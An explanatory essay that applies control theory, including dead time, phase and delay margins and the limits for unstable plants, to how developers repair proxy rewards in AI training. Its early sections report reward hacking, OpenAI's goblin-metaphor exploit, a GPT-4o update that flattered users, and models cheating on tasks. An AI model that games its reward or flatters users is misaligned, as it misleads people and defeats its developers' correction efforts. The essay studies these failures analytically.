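# Delay-induced instability in feedback control and its application to correcting reward proxies

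## Feedback loops, reward proxies and the delay between them

In a feedback loop, a controller, which can be a person or an automatic system, repeatedly measures a result, compares it with a target and acts to shrink the difference. Thermostats and autopilots work this way. If a correction takes time to show its effect, the controller keeps reacting to an error that its earlier corrections have already begun to remove, and the result swings past the target. When the corrections are strong and the delay is long, the swings grow instead of dying out. Engineers call this delay-induced instability, and for simple systems they can calculate exactly when it sets in.

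AI developers also run a correction loop. They train a system to raise a measurable score, discover that it has learned to do so in a way they did not want, change the score and train again. Each change can take days or months to show in the system's behaviour. It is much less clear whether this loop is prone to the same instability, partly because training after each change pushes the system towards whatever behaviour still scores well.

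### A shower with a long pipe

Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, gives an everyday example. A bather finds the water too cold and turns up the hot tap. The temperature doesn't change at first, because the hot water still has to travel along the pipe, so the bather turns the tap further. Then the water arrives far too hot. The bather turns the tap down, again feels no change for a while, turns it down some more and ends up cold.

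The target is the temperature the bather wants, and the measurement is what the skin feels. The bather is the controller, the part of the loop that decides on corrections. The plumbing is the plant, the engineers' term for the thing under control. Gain is how large a correction the controller makes for an error of a given size, so someone who wrenches the tap round at a slight chill has a high gain. Dead time is a delay during which a correction has no visible effect. *Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations*, which uses the same example, calculates it as the length of the pipe divided by the speed of the water, so ten metres of pipe at one metre per second give ten seconds.

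Budd's equation puts these together. Let $T(t)$ be the temperature at time $t$, measured from the ideal, $d$ the dead time and $k$ the gain. Then

$$\frac{dT(t)}{dt} = -k\,T(t-d).$$

The temperature's current rate of change depends on the error $d$ seconds ago. Without dead time, the error decays whatever the gain $k$, but with dead time the outcome depends on the product $kd$. If $kd$ is below $1/e$ (about 0.37), the temperature settles without swinging. Between $1/e$ and $\pi/2$ (about 1.57), it swings but still settles, and above $\pi/2$ the swings grow. With the ten-second pipe, the temperature settles smoothly if the bather's adjustments change it by 0.03 degrees per second for each degree of error. At 0.1, the water runs hot and cold before settling, and at 0.2 it never settles.

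Each of those turns of the tap is in the right direction for the temperature felt on the skin. But *Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations* explains that a large gain fails because the temperature at the shower head does not adequately represent the state of the system, which includes all the water already in the pipe.

The delay can also occur in the measurement. In a University of Cambridge laboratory exercise, engineering students control a shower heater to learn that a higher gain improves control only up to a point, and that feedback can become unstable, especially when measurements arrive late. In a linear loop, one whose responses scale in proportion to its inputs, stability depends on the total delay around the loop, not on where the delay occurs.

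### Scores that stand in for what people want

Nobody can write down "a helpful, honest, well-judged answer" as a formula, but training needs a number. So developers use a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what they want, and train the policy, the AI system's way of choosing its outputs, to raise it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^{\star}(x,y)$ for the real but unobserved value of an output $y$ in response to a prompt $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy. The difference between them is the proxy gap:

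$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y).$$

An exploit is a behaviour that raises $\tilde r$ without serving what the designers want. The survey defines reward hacking as optimization systematically shifting the policy towards outputs that maximize the proxy while the real value falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high score usually goes with quality. Stronger optimization then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs that the evaluator's training data hardly covered, where superficial features can dominate the score. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* had already described how a badly specified reward can lead an agent to put collecting reward above other measures of success.

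In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the proxy is itself the product of training. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices a reward model, usually a second neural network, learns to predict human judgements. In the standard Bradley–Terry form, the predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The policy then writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from wandering too far from where it started, so that training maximizes

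$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference version of it, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ scales the penalty for that difference. Developers can also take scores from an AI judge or automatic checks such as software tests, and they often combine several signals.

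OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents an exploit in unusual detail. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT users a "Nerdy" personality and trained for it with a reward for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The models began to use goblin metaphors habitually, and the habit spread to conversations where nobody had chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI says it likely spread because model outputs containing these metaphors were used in later training as examples to imitate.

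This exploit was relatively mild, and it probably doesn't count as reward hacking in the strict sense, which requires real performance to get worse. It is a useful example because of its dates.

### People as the controller

The parts of the shower loop have fairly natural counterparts in repairing a proxy reward. In the table, a patch is a change to the proxy reward meant to stop an exploit from being rewarded.

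| Part of the loop | Shower | Repair of a proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The temperature the bather wants | What the designers want, much of it unwritten |
| Measurement | Skin | Evaluations, user complaints, staff who notice something odd |
| Controller | The bather | The people who decide on patches |
| What the controller adjusts | The tap | The proxy reward: its terms, their weights, or the data behind the reward model |
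| Plant | The plumbing | The policy together with the process that trains it |
| Gain | How far the tap turns per degree of error | How large a patch people make for an exploit of a given severity |
| Delay | Travel time in the pipe | Time from the appearance of an exploit to a change in behaviour |

Some rows fit better than others. "Gain" is at best a rough quantity on the AI side, because the severity of an exploit has no unit, unlike temperature. The AI side also has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, training scores the policy's outputs and adjusts the policy many times between patches. The people who issue the patches form the slower outer loop. The plant row fits worst, because training will find whatever behavior is still rewarded after a patch, and water does not adapt to the tap in this way.

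### Where the time goes

The correction delay, the last row of the table, has four components. Discovery lasts until someone notices the exploit. Diagnosis lasts until someone knows which part of the reward or the data causes it. Patching lasts until someone has changed that part, and retraining lasts until a policy trained on the changed reward is in use. OpenAI's account of the goblins does not use these four stages, but its dates are consistent with them.

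OpenAI discovered the habit in November 2025, after launching the model GPT-5.1. Users had complained of an overfamiliar tone, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher asked to include goblins in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit may have started earlier, and its prevalence did not look especially alarming at the time.

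OpenAI took months to diagnose the problem. Mentions of creatures had become even more frequent by GPT-5.4, when OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. It retired the personality in mid-March 2026. It also changed training by removing the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtering creature words out of the data.

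The effect of the delay appeared in GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. Someone who watched only the outputs could easily have concluded that the training fix was too weak and strengthened it, like the bather who turns the tap a second time. OpenAI knew that the model predated the fix, and it added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding agent, as a stopgap.

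Some corrections are much quicker. OpenAI reversed a faulty update to GPT-4o about five days after its rollout began. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update, which made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, began to roll out on Thursday, April 24, 2025. The fault was clear by Sunday. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

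OpenAI could act that quickly because it had an earlier version without the fault and didn't retrain the model. Restoring that version left the reward unchanged, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* still listed refinements to its core training techniques as future work. OpenAI could also have discovered the fault sooner, since some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The formal evaluations generally looked good and trial users seemed to like the model, so OpenAI went ahead.

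The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was meant to improve the proxy. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Better monitoring would have shortened the sycophancy episode. It would have helped less with the goblins, because OpenAI had already counted them in November. The delay there came from finding the cause and waiting for a model trained without it.

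### Whether continual correction is enough

Feedback is attractive because it works without accurate knowledge of the system being controlled. A person can adjust an unfamiliar shower to a comfortable temperature knowing nothing about the boiler. By the same reasoning, a proxy reward need not be perfect so long as people keep correcting it. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, attributes a similar view to "many practitioners", without naming any. They would rather learn from experiments, human feedback and gradual deployment than from formal analysis. Recent news gives this view some support. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Continual correction should reduce cheating, but the lower rate does not show that correction was the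 cause, or how long each correction took.

In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that ad-hoc patches are insufficient, mainly because policies and evaluators adapt to each other and often settle on shared blind spots, in which case even a timely patch could fail. This reason has little to do with how late the patches come.

The objection from control theory is separate and applies even to correct patches. For example, human raters tend to favour long answers, reward models pick up the preference, and policies learn to pad. Suppose a developer adds a length penalty, sees no change because the model in use predates it, and doubles the penalty. The next model's answers could then be too short to be useful, and the developer might overreact again. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a swing into the opposite fault, so they are evidence of delay but not of oscillation.

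How seriously to take the objection depends on how fast an exploit grows while nobody is correcting it, how strong the patches are, and whether people keep track of patches that have not yet taken effect. The two sides rarely state these things. Control engineers measure part of this with the delay margin, the extra delay a stable loop can take before it becomes unstable. In AI, a theorem about proxies that designers update periodically concerns how far an optimizer can safely move between updates.

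### Alignment as a control problem

Perrier's paper argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It sorts the places where people can intervene into a stack of ten layers, from hardware up to society, with training at layer 5 and preferences and rewards at layer 8. Perrier does not reject trial and error but wants a principled account of when and how to adapt. A small worked model shows what this might look like:

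$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^{\top} w_t + v_t.$$

In Perrier's model, the policy's parameters $w$ change by a correction $u$ plus noise $\xi$, and an observer sees a behavioural score $y$, which is a weighted sum of the parameters plus noise $v$. Standard methods then give the best gain. Each correction takes effect at the next step, and the score reflects it immediately. To represent dead time, one would replace $u_t$ with $u_{t-d}$, and the controller would have to store the $d$ corrections that have not yet taken effect. Perrier does not do this, and a gain calculated without the delay carries no guarantee when there is one. The closest the paper comes to discussing delay is a remark that law and society adapt slowly compared with technology.

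*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives six design principles for AI agents from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication. It describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as regulation of the policy by the reward model, whereas in the table above the reward model is closer to the tap. The paper concludes that the reward model's accuracy and coverage limit how far an agent can improve, and that working on the reward model is likely to help more than scaling up the policy.

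Their paper uses delay as a label in ranking three kinds of work by the quality of the feedback an agent gets: code generation, where feedback is immediate and binary; computer use, where it is immediate and rich; and automated research, where it is "sparse, delayed". They advise more conservative action where feedback is poor, but they base this advice on how little information the feedback carries and do not examine how its delay affects the stability of the loop.

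## How dead time turns correction into oscillation

In a linear loop, engineers can calculate how cautious a controller with late feedback has to be. The usual method, which Caltech's *Frequency Domain Analysis* teaches, is to follow signals around the loop. If an engineer cut the loop at one point and sent a sine wave into one side of the cut, a sine wave of the same frequency would come out of the other. Only its size and timing could differ, and these are usually enough to tell whether the closed loop settles.

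### A correction that arrives half a cycle late

Suppose the water in a shower swings between one degree too warm and one degree too cold, completing a cycle every ten seconds. The controller's correction mirrors the error, cooling the water when it is too warm and heating it when it is too cold. If the correction acts immediately, it always opposes the error. If it acts five seconds late, the cooling triggered when the water was warmest arrives when the water is coldest, and makes it colder still.

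Let the error be $\sin\omega t$, where $\omega$ is the frequency in radians per second and $2\pi$ radians make one full cycle, or 360°. The correction is $-\sin\omega t$. Delayed by half a cycle, the correction becomes $-\sin(\omega t-\pi)$, which equals the original error, $\sin\omega t$. The oscillation dies out if it shrinks with each pass around the feedback loop, and continues forever if it stays the same size.

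Phase lag is how far one oscillation trails another, measured as a fraction of a cycle in degrees. For a dead time $T$ it takes one line to calculate. The delay turns $\sin\omega t$ into

$$\sin\big(\omega(t-T)\big)=\sin(\omega t-\omega T),$$

a wave of exactly the same size that trails the original by $\omega T$ radians. Frazzoli (2010), in *Time delays*, uses a wave that repeats every 10 time units and a delay of 2.5 units, which gives a lag of a quarter of a cycle, or 90°. For a wave that repeats every 5 units, the same delay is already half a cycle. For one that repeats every 100 units it is only 9°.

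So a given dead time hardly affects slow errors but matters a great deal for fast ones. The lag keeps growing with frequency, so any loop with dead time has some frequency at which the wave returns half a cycle late. Whether this does any harm depends on how large the wave is when it returns.

### Crossover frequency and the margins

In most loops, a slow wave grows on each trip around the loop and a fast one shrinks. The growth of a slow wave usually doesn't make the loop unstable, because the wave returns with little lag and so strongly opposes the error. At the crossover frequency, $\omega_c$, a wave returns at its original size.

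Engineers use two numbers to measure how far a loop is from instability. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can take before a full-sized wave returns half a cycle late. It equals 180° minus the lag at the crossover frequency. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can rise before the wave that returns half a cycle late also returns at full size.

Lessard's *Stability margins* works through a loop that has no dead time, so all of its lag comes from its components. At the crossover frequency of about 0.8 radians per second, the lag is about 135°, which leaves a phase margin of 45°. The lag reaches 180° at about 3 radians per second, where a wave returns at roughly a tenth of its size. The gain could therefore rise about tenfold before the loop becomes unstable, and an exact calculation puts the limit at a factor of 11. Mirkin's *Introduction to Control* gives 45° to 60° of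 phase and a factor of about two to four in gain as rules of thumb for adequate margins.

The delay margin follows from the phase margin. Add an extra dead time $\tau$ to a stable loop. It doesn't change the size of any wave, so the crossover frequency stays where it was, and the lag there grows by $\omega_c\tau$. The loop reaches the edge of stability when this extra lag has used up the phase margin $\varphi_m$, so

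$$\text{delay margin}=\frac{\varphi_m}{\omega_c},$$

with $\varphi_m$ in radians. The division by $\omega_c$ makes a large difference. Mirkin compares two loops that are identical except that one is a hundred times faster. Both have a phase margin of 135°, which looks very comfortable. The slow loop crosses over at 0.1 radians per second and can take 23.6 seconds of extra delay, while the fast one crosses over at 10 and can take 0.236 seconds.

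The formula holds for a loop that is stable without delay, has a single crossover frequency and returns very fast waves at less than their original size. With more than one crossover, a longer delay can make an unstable loop stable again. In Mirkin (2024), *Time Delays in Control Systems*, a weakly damped oscillator under delayed feedback is stable for delays up to 0.25 time units, unstable from there to 3.78, stable again up to 5.60, and unstable for every longer delay. In the second stable range, the push arrives between half a cycle and a full cycle late, when it opposes the oscillator's motion. A designer can hardly rely on this effect when the delay is uncertain.

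### The simplest loop worked in full

The shower equation from the previous section is the simplest loop with dead time. With $x$ for the error and $T$ for the dead time, it reads

$$\frac{dx(t)}{dt}=-k\,x(t-T).$$

Take $k=0.5$ per day. The controller then changes the result at a daily rate equal to half the error that existed $T$ days earlier.

We can find the limit of stability by cutting the loop and sending in $\sin\omega t$. The plant adds up, or integrates, the corrections over time. The integral of $\sin\omega t$ is $-\cos(\omega t)/\omega$, which is the same wave a quarter of a cycle late and divided by $\omega$. With the gain $k$ included, the wave returns at $k/\omega$ times its original size. Its lag is $\pi/2$ from the integration plus $\omega T$ from the dead time $T$.

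The returning wave has its original size when $k/\omega=1$, so the crossover frequency is simply $k$. The lag there is $\pi/2+kT$, which leaves a phase margin of

$$\varphi_m=\pi-\left(\frac{\pi}{2}+kT\right)=\frac{\pi}{2}-kT.$$

The loop is stable as long as this is positive, which gives the limit stated earlier, $kT<\pi/2$. At $k=0.5$ per day, the dead time must be less than 3.14 days.

At the limit, where $k=\pi/(2T)$, the function $x(t)=\cos kt$ solves the equation because its rate of change, $-k\sin kt$, equals $-k\cos(kt-\pi/2)$. This wave repeats every $2\pi/k$, so its period is $4T$. The dead time needs to add only a quarter cycle of lag because the integration adds another quarter. With a dead time of 3.14 days, the error would oscillate with a period of 12.6 days without growing or shrinking.

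A stricter requirement is that the error should shrink without ever overshooting. For this, try a solution that simply decays, $x(t)=e^{-rt}$. Substituting it gives

$$-r\,e^{-rt}=-k\,e^{-r(t-T)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=r\,e^{-rT}.$$

As $r$ grows, the right-hand side rises to a maximum of $1/(eT)$ at $r=1/T$ and then falls. A decay rate $r$ that satisfies the equation therefore exists only if $kT\le1/e$, which is Budd's threshold for settling without swings. At $k=0.5$ per day, the dead time can be at most 0.74 days, less than a quarter of the limit for stability.

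Up to the same threshold, the response to a single sudden jump never changes sign, according to a result in *On exponential stability of linear and nonlinear delay differential equations* (Berezansky, Braverman and Domoshnitsky, 2026), a review of the mathematics. This rules out overshoot after such a jump, which the existence of one decaying solution doesn't do by itself.

Suppose an error of 10 units appears on day 0 and the dead time is 4 days, which is past the limit. The controller issues 5 units of correction per day, but none takes effect until day 4. The error then falls, reaching zero on day 6. The controller now issues no correction, which is right for the error it measures, but 15 units issued earlier have yet to take effect, and by day 10 they have pushed the error to $-15$. The same thing then happens in the other direction, and the error peaks at about $+21$ midway between days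 17 and 18.

With a dead time of half a day, the same error never crosses zero. With a dead time of 2 days, it overshoots to $-5$ on day 6, rises to about $+2.4$ near day 11, and keeps shrinking by roughly half with each swing.

A very short dead time even speeds up the final approach. At $kT=1/e$ the error eventually decays at a rate of $1/T$, $e$ times faster than with no delay, because the controller reacts to an older and therefore larger error. The benefit disappears quickly as the delay grows.

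### A plant that recovers by itself

The water temperature in the shower equation stays wherever the last correction left it. Many plants instead drift back towards their resting state. Lessard's *Delay and delay margin* analyses such a plant with 0.2 seconds of dead time. If the controller applies a correction proportional to the error, with gain $K$, the loop obeys

$$\frac{dx(t)}{dt}=-x(t)-K\,x(t-0.2),$$

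with time in seconds. The first term on the right is the plant's own recovery, which acts without delay.

A sine wave sent around this loop returns at $K/\sqrt{1+\omega^2}$ times its original size, with a lag of $\arctan\omega+0.2\,\omega$. Without dead time only the arctangent would remain. It never reaches even 90°, so any gain would be stable. With dead time, the lag reaches half a cycle when

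$$\arctan\omega+0.2\,\omega=\pi.$$

A numerical solution gives $\omega\approx8.44$ radians per second. The wave at this frequency returns at its original size when $K=\sqrt{1+8.44^2}\approx8.50$, which is the largest gain the loop can take. Lessard reads about 8.4 off a graph. Without the 0.2 seconds of dead time, the gain would have no upper limit.

Frazzoli gives the same plant a dead time of one second. The lag then reaches half a cycle at about 2.03 radians per second, and the largest stable gain is 2.26.

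These limits also restrict how much of a constant disturbance proportional correction can remove. Suppose the disturbance would shift the result by one unit without correction. Proportional correction leaves a shift of $1/(1+K)$, which could be made arbitrarily small if there were no dead time. With 0.2 seconds of dead time, at least 10.5% of the disturbance remains, and with one second, at least 31%. A controller that also accumulates past errors can remove this constant shift, but it has its own stability limit.

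At a gain of 8.5, the plant's own recovery raises the tolerable dead time only from 0.185 to 0.2 seconds. It helps much more at low gains. If $K$ is below 1, no wave returns at its original size, so there is no crossover frequency and no delay can make the loop unstable. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) states that if a loop with constant coefficients is stable without such a recovery term, it stays stable when one is added. An error that grows when left uncorrected has the opposite effect and sets a much harder limit on delay.

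### Fast correction or tolerance for delay

For the simplest loop, with gain $k$, the longest tolerable dead time is $\pi/(2k)$. Doubling the gain halves this limit. An undelayed loop shrinks its error at the rate $k$, so raising the gain for faster correction reduces the delay the loop can tolerate.

In other loops the trade-off can be slightly worse, because a higher gain often reduces the phase margin as well as raising the crossover frequency. In one exercise in *Delay and delay margin*, a tenfold rise in gain moves the crossover from about 0.5 to 5 radians per second and lowers the phase margin from 100° to 85°. The delay margin falls by nearly a factor of twelve, from 3.49 seconds to 0.296 seconds.

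Engineers therefore keep the gain well below the limit. Mirkin's rules of thumb call for a gain margin of two to four and a phase margin of 45° to 60°. In the simplest loop, the first puts $kT$ between about 0.39 and 0.79, and the second puts it between 0.52 and 0.79. Either way, the gain is at most half of what would make the loop unstable. The lowest value, 0.39, is close to $1/e$, where overshoot disappears.

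Frazzoli recommends first designing the controller as if there were no dead time, then subtracting $\omega_cT$ from its phase margin. If too little margin remains, the designer can lower the gain, which lowers the crossover frequency. The designer can also add phase lead, which roughly means making the controller respond to the error's trend as well as its size. After either change, the designer repeats the check.

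The same arithmetic gives a rough scale for repairing a reward. About four months passed between OpenAI's discovery of the goblin habit and its change to training. In the simplest loop, a controller with a four-month dead time that reacts only to the currently observed error must correct at a rate below 39% of that error per month to avoid growing swings, and no more than about 9% to avoid overshoot. Nobody has shown that reward repair follows this equation, and OpenAI removed the faulty signal outright instead of adjusting it month by month.

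### Why gradual lag is less dangerous

In everyday speech, "delay" can mean either dead time or gradual lag. With dead time, a correction has no effect at first, and then its whole effect arrives at once. With gradual lag, the effect begins immediately and builds up, as when a heavy pan warms on a stove.

A gradual lag shrinks fast waves as well as delaying them. In an example from lecture slides by NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the yearly temperature swing five feet underground arrives 35° late, or about five weeks, and is 55% of its size at the surface. A pure delay of five weeks would have left the swing at full size. In a feedback loop, this shrinking helps protect against instability because the waves that lag most also return smallest. A single gradual lag, such as the one in Lessard's plant without its dead time, can't make a proportional loop unstable at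 any gain.

Several small lags together can make a feedback loop unstable. In the textbook chapter *Robust Performance*, Åström and Murray compare a plant that has one gradual lag of a second with another that has two further lags of 0.025 seconds each. Without feedback, the two plants respond almost identically when a constant input is switched on. With feedback at a gain of 100, only the first is stable. A developer who tests only how a plant responds to a single correction could easily miss lags of this size.

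The second plant's two small lags add up to an average delay of 0.05 seconds, and the loop stays stable up to a gain of about 84. Replacing these lags with a dead time of 0.05 seconds lowers the limit to about 32.

This is an instance of a general theorem about loops in which parts of a correction arrive after different delays. *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (Bernard and Crauste, 2014) proves that, among delay distributions with the same average and tails that fall off exponentially, a single fixed delay is the worst case for stability. If the loop is stable when the whole correction arrives after exactly the average delay, it is also stable when the arrivals are spread out around that average.

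The theorem is useful when people know only roughly how long corrections take. Suppose part of a patch takes effect within a day through a change to the system prompt, and the rest takes effect months later through retraining. Treating the weighted average of the two delays as dead time would overstate the risk of instability, at least in a linear loop with a single error.

A controller can also partly undo a gradual lag by pushing harder at first, since the plant has already begun to respond, but it can't do this for dead time. Slides for *Multivariable Control* (2019), a course at LTH, Lund University, separate a system into a part that the designer can shape freely and a part that only adds lag. Dead time belongs to the second part, so the designer has to choose a crossover frequency low enough for the loop to tolerate that lag.

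### What the linear theory takes for granted

All the limits above assume a constant delay, but people take longer to find and fix some faults than others, and their gain varies too. This variation matters little for the simplest loop. Berezansky and colleagues cite a theorem that, when gain and delay both vary, the loop still settles if the total gain over each delay period stays positive and eventually remains below $3/2$ by a fixed amount. At $k=0.5$ per day, that lowers the guaranteed limit from 3.14 days to 3. If several corrections with different delays and varying gains act on the same error, the guaranteed limit for the sum of gain times delay drops further, to 1. The equations also assume continuous measurement, so a controller that measures only at intervals adds more delay.

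Another assumption is that deviations from the target are small. Most real plants are nonlinear, and engineers replace them with a linear approximation that holds near the target. If the approximation is stable, small errors die out, but the plant may not return to the target after a large enough disturbance. If the approximation is unstable, errors grow at first, though not necessarily forever.

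Notes from Florida State University show this for the delayed logistic equation, a model of a population whose growth depends on how crowded it was one time unit earlier:

$$\frac{dy(t)}{dt}=\alpha\,y(t)\,\big(1-y(t-1)\big).$$

Near the population's resting value of 1, a small deviation obeys the shower equation with $k=\alpha$ and a dead time of 1, so the linear theory puts the stability limit at $\alpha=\pi/2$. At $\alpha=1$ the population oscillates and then settles. At $\alpha=2$ it enters a steady cycle with a period of about 5. The linear theory correctly predicts that the steady state becomes unstable between those two values, but not how large the resulting swings will be. For reward repair, this means that an unstable loop could alternate indefinitely between two moderate faults instead of producing increasingly extreme patches.

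The third assumption, and the hardest to carry over to AI, is a fixed plant. Control engineers know that plants vary, and they use margins partly to absorb this variation. Åström and Murray simulate a car's cruise control on a 3° slope with masses from 1,600 to 2,000 kilograms, three different gears and speeds from 10 to 40 metres per second. One controller with fixed settings works across all these conditions, with the largest speed errors between 0.2 and 0.6 metres per second. They also derive a condition that guarantees stability even when the exact difference between the plant and its model is unknown, as long as that difference is stable and stays within a known bound at each frequency.

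A policy changes in response to each patch, unlike a car's mass, which does not depend on what the controller did last. There is no obvious way to state a bound on the policy's change in advance.

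## The longest delay that can be tolerated when the error grows by itself

Engineers call a plant unstable if its error grows when nobody corrects it. A broom balanced upright on a fingertip is unstable because the further it tilts, the faster it falls. A shower that is too cold, by contrast, stays too cold until somebody turns the tap. A longer pipe increases the delay before the temperature changes, but adjusting the tap more cautiously can always make up for this. If a controller corrects an unstable plant too cautiously, the error grows faster than the corrections reduce it.

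In the simplest unstable plant, the error grows in proportion to its size:

$$\frac{dx(t)}{dt}=p\,x(t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad x(t)=x(0)\,e^{pt}.$$

The growth rate $p$ is also called an unstable pole. At $p=0.1$ per day, an uncorrected error doubles about once a week.

### The limit for proportional correction

With a proportional correction of gain $K$ and a dead time $T$, the loop obeys

$$\frac{dx(t)}{dt}=p\,x(t)-K\,x(t-T).$$

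Any gain $K$ above $p$ stabilizes the loop when there is no dead time, and the error then shrinks at the rate $K-p$. If the loop has a dead time $T$, a stabilizing gain exists only when $pT$ is below 1.

The case $K=p$, in which the correction would exactly cancel the growth if it arrived at once, shows where the 1 comes from. If the error is rising steadily by $a$ units per day, the error of $T$ days ago was smaller by $aT$. The correction responds to that smaller error, so it leaves growth of $p\,aT$ per day uncancelled. When $pT=1$, this growth equals $a$ and the rise sustains itself. When $pT$ is larger, the rise accelerates.

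A higher gain doesn't help. A wave of frequency $\omega$ returns from this loop at $K/\sqrt{\omega^2+p^2}$ times its original size, so the crossover frequency is $\omega_c=\sqrt{K^2-p^2}$. The phase margin without dead time is $\arctan(\omega_c/p)$, and dividing it by $\omega_c$ gives the longest tolerable dead time:

$$T_{\max}=\frac{\arctan(\omega_c/p)}{\omega_c}<\frac{1}{p}.$$

The inequality holds because the arctangent of a positive number is smaller than the number itself. $T_{\max}$ comes closest to $1/p$ when the gain is barely above $p$, where the error hardly shrinks. At $pT=0.5$, the gain must lie between $p$ and $2.54\,p$. At $pT=0.9$, the upper limit falls to $1.17\,p$, and at $pT=1$ no gain works.

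### A limit for every fixed linear controller

A controller can also respond to how fast the error is changing, which engineers call proportional-derivative control. *Parametric analysis of the admissible control-loop delay during balancing* (Balogh, 2024) reports that this raises the limit for the plant above from $pT=1$ to $pT=2$. One might expect a controller that stores and combines past measurements to raise it further.

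*On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) proves that if the plant has a real unstable pole $p$, the delay margin is at most $2/p$ for any linear time-invariant (LTI) controller, meaning a linear controller that follows the same rule at all times.

The proof compares dead time with a filter that leaves the size of every wave unchanged and adds a phase lag of $2\arctan(\varepsilon\omega)$ at frequency $\omega$, where $\varepsilon$ is an adjustable setting. The filter also removes any signal that grows as $e^{t/\varepsilon}$.

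1. Take any controller that stabilizes the plant without delay, and insert the filter with a very small $\varepsilon$. The loop stays stable.
2. Increase $\varepsilon$ to $1/p$. The filter now removes exactly the growing error $e^{pt}$, so the controller can't stop it.
3. At some $\varepsilon$ on the way, the loop must have reached the edge of stability, where a wave of some frequency $\omega$ circulates without growing or shrinking.
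4. A dead time of $2\arctan(\varepsilon\omega)/\omega$ gives this wave the same lag, so the wave circulates with that dead time too. This dead time is shorter than $2\varepsilon$, and therefore shorter than $2/p$.

Better tuning cannot pass the limit because the argument doesn't depend on the controller's settings. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2019) explains the difficulty in terms of frequencies. If the delay may be anything from zero to $T$, then for every frequency above $2\pi/T$, some delay in that range brings a full-sized wave back at exactly the wrong moment. The controller therefore has to stabilize the system at lower frequencies, and when the error grows fast, there isn't enough time to do that.

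The delay margin requires a single controller to work at every delay from zero up to the limit, so the theorem is about delays that aren't known exactly. A controller built for one precisely known delay can tolerate a delay longer than this limit by predicting the error.

Some errors oscillate while they grow, in proportion to $e^{rt\cos\theta}\cos(rt\sin\theta)$. For these, Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, restate Middleton and Miller's bound. It has one form for angles up to about 49° and another, with $\theta$ in radians, for larger ones:

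$$\frac{2\cos\theta+\pi\sin\theta}{r}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{(\pi+2\theta)\sin\theta}{r}.$$

At $\theta=0$ the error does not oscillate and the bound is $2/r$, as before. At $\theta=90°$ the error oscillates without growing, and the bound is $2\pi/r$, one full period. Between these angles, oscillation raises the bound a little. With $r=1$ and $\theta=45°$, the error grows at a rate of 0.71 and the bound is 3.64, whereas the bound for an error that grows at the same rate without oscillating is 2.83.

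Middleton and Miller also determined which plants have a limit. If the error dies out by itself, a controller that does nothing tolerates any delay. If the error stays where it is, as in the shower, then for any given delay a sufficiently cautious controller can tolerate it. A finite limit exists only if the plant has an unstable pole other than zero. Poles that produce oscillations that never die out count as unstable here.

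### How much of the limit a real controller can use

Middleton and Miller showed that controllers can achieve a delay margin arbitrarily close to $2/p$ if the plant has one unstable pole and doesn't initially respond in the wrong direction. They did not intend these controllers for practical use. In their worked example, the controllers with nearly the longest possible delay margin had very poor gain margins, so a small error in estimating the plant's gain would have made the loop unstable.

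Wrong-way responses lower the limit further. Such a response is described by a number $z$, and its wrong-way phase lasts on the order of $1/z$. If $z$ is larger than $p$, the bound on the delay is $2/p-2/z$, which falls to zero as $z$ approaches $p$.

Ringh and colleagues examined a plant with $p=0.1081$ and $z=10$, for which the delay limit is $2/0.1081-2/10$, or about 18.3 time units. They looked for a controller that could tolerate a 1.5-fold rise in gain and 15° of extra lag at the same time as the delay. These margins are smaller than the usual rule-of-thumb margins. The controller they found tolerated a delay of only 2.25 time units, though their method is conservative and a better controller may exist.

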